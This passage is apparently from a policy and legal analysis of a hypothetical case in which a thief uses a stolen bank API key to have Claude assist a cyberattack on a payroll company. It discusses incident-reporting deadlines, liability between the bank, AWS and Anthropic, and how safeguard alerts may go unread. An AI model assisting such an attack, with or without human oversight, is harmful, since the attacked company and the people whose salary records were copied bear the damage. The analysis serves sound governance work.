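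Larger losses wouldn't necessarily change this. Even if the attack had spread to the payroll company's clients and caused $2 billion in property damage, it would qualify as a catastrophic cyberattack only if Claude had acted without meaningful human oversight. It would probably meet that test if the thief had started an agent and left it running for a week, but it would not if the thief had approved each step, even though the victims would have lost just as much. California would require Anthropic to report a qualifying attack within 15 days of discovering it, and New York would require a report within 72 hours.

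The EU's code might require a report for the smaller attack, since its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches and has no billion-dollar minimum. That deadline would also start only when Anthropic learned that Claude was involved.

Other laws are more likely to apply. The payroll company would probably have to notify the people whose salary records the thief copied. The bank may have to report the stolen key to its regulator, depending on where it operates. If the key only allowed calls to the model, the bank may have lost no customer data and have nobody else to notify.

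If the payroll company couldn't find the thief, it might sue the bank for leaving a long-lived key in use, AWS for waiting from day 4 to day 6, or Anthropic for selling a model that helped with the attack. How a court would divide the blame is uncertain. The split between the bank and AWS would depend heavily on whether their contract makes the bank responsible for everything done under its account or only for what its own staff and users do. A bank's lawyers should check that wording before the bank issues any keys.

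If the bank had used Fable through Foundry, Anthropic could have read the flagged requests itself and would have known enough by day 6 to judge whether it had to report the attack. But under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on Bedrock, the alert would have gone to the bank, and perhaps nobody at AWS or Anthropic would have read it.

Neither the AI laws nor the companies' public terms require anyone to warn the payroll company on any of these platforms. Its name was probably in the prompts that AWS's reviewer read on day 6. A distribution contract could require the host to warn any identifiable target as soon as a reviewer confirms an attack, which in this case would have given the payroll company six more days to find the intruder.
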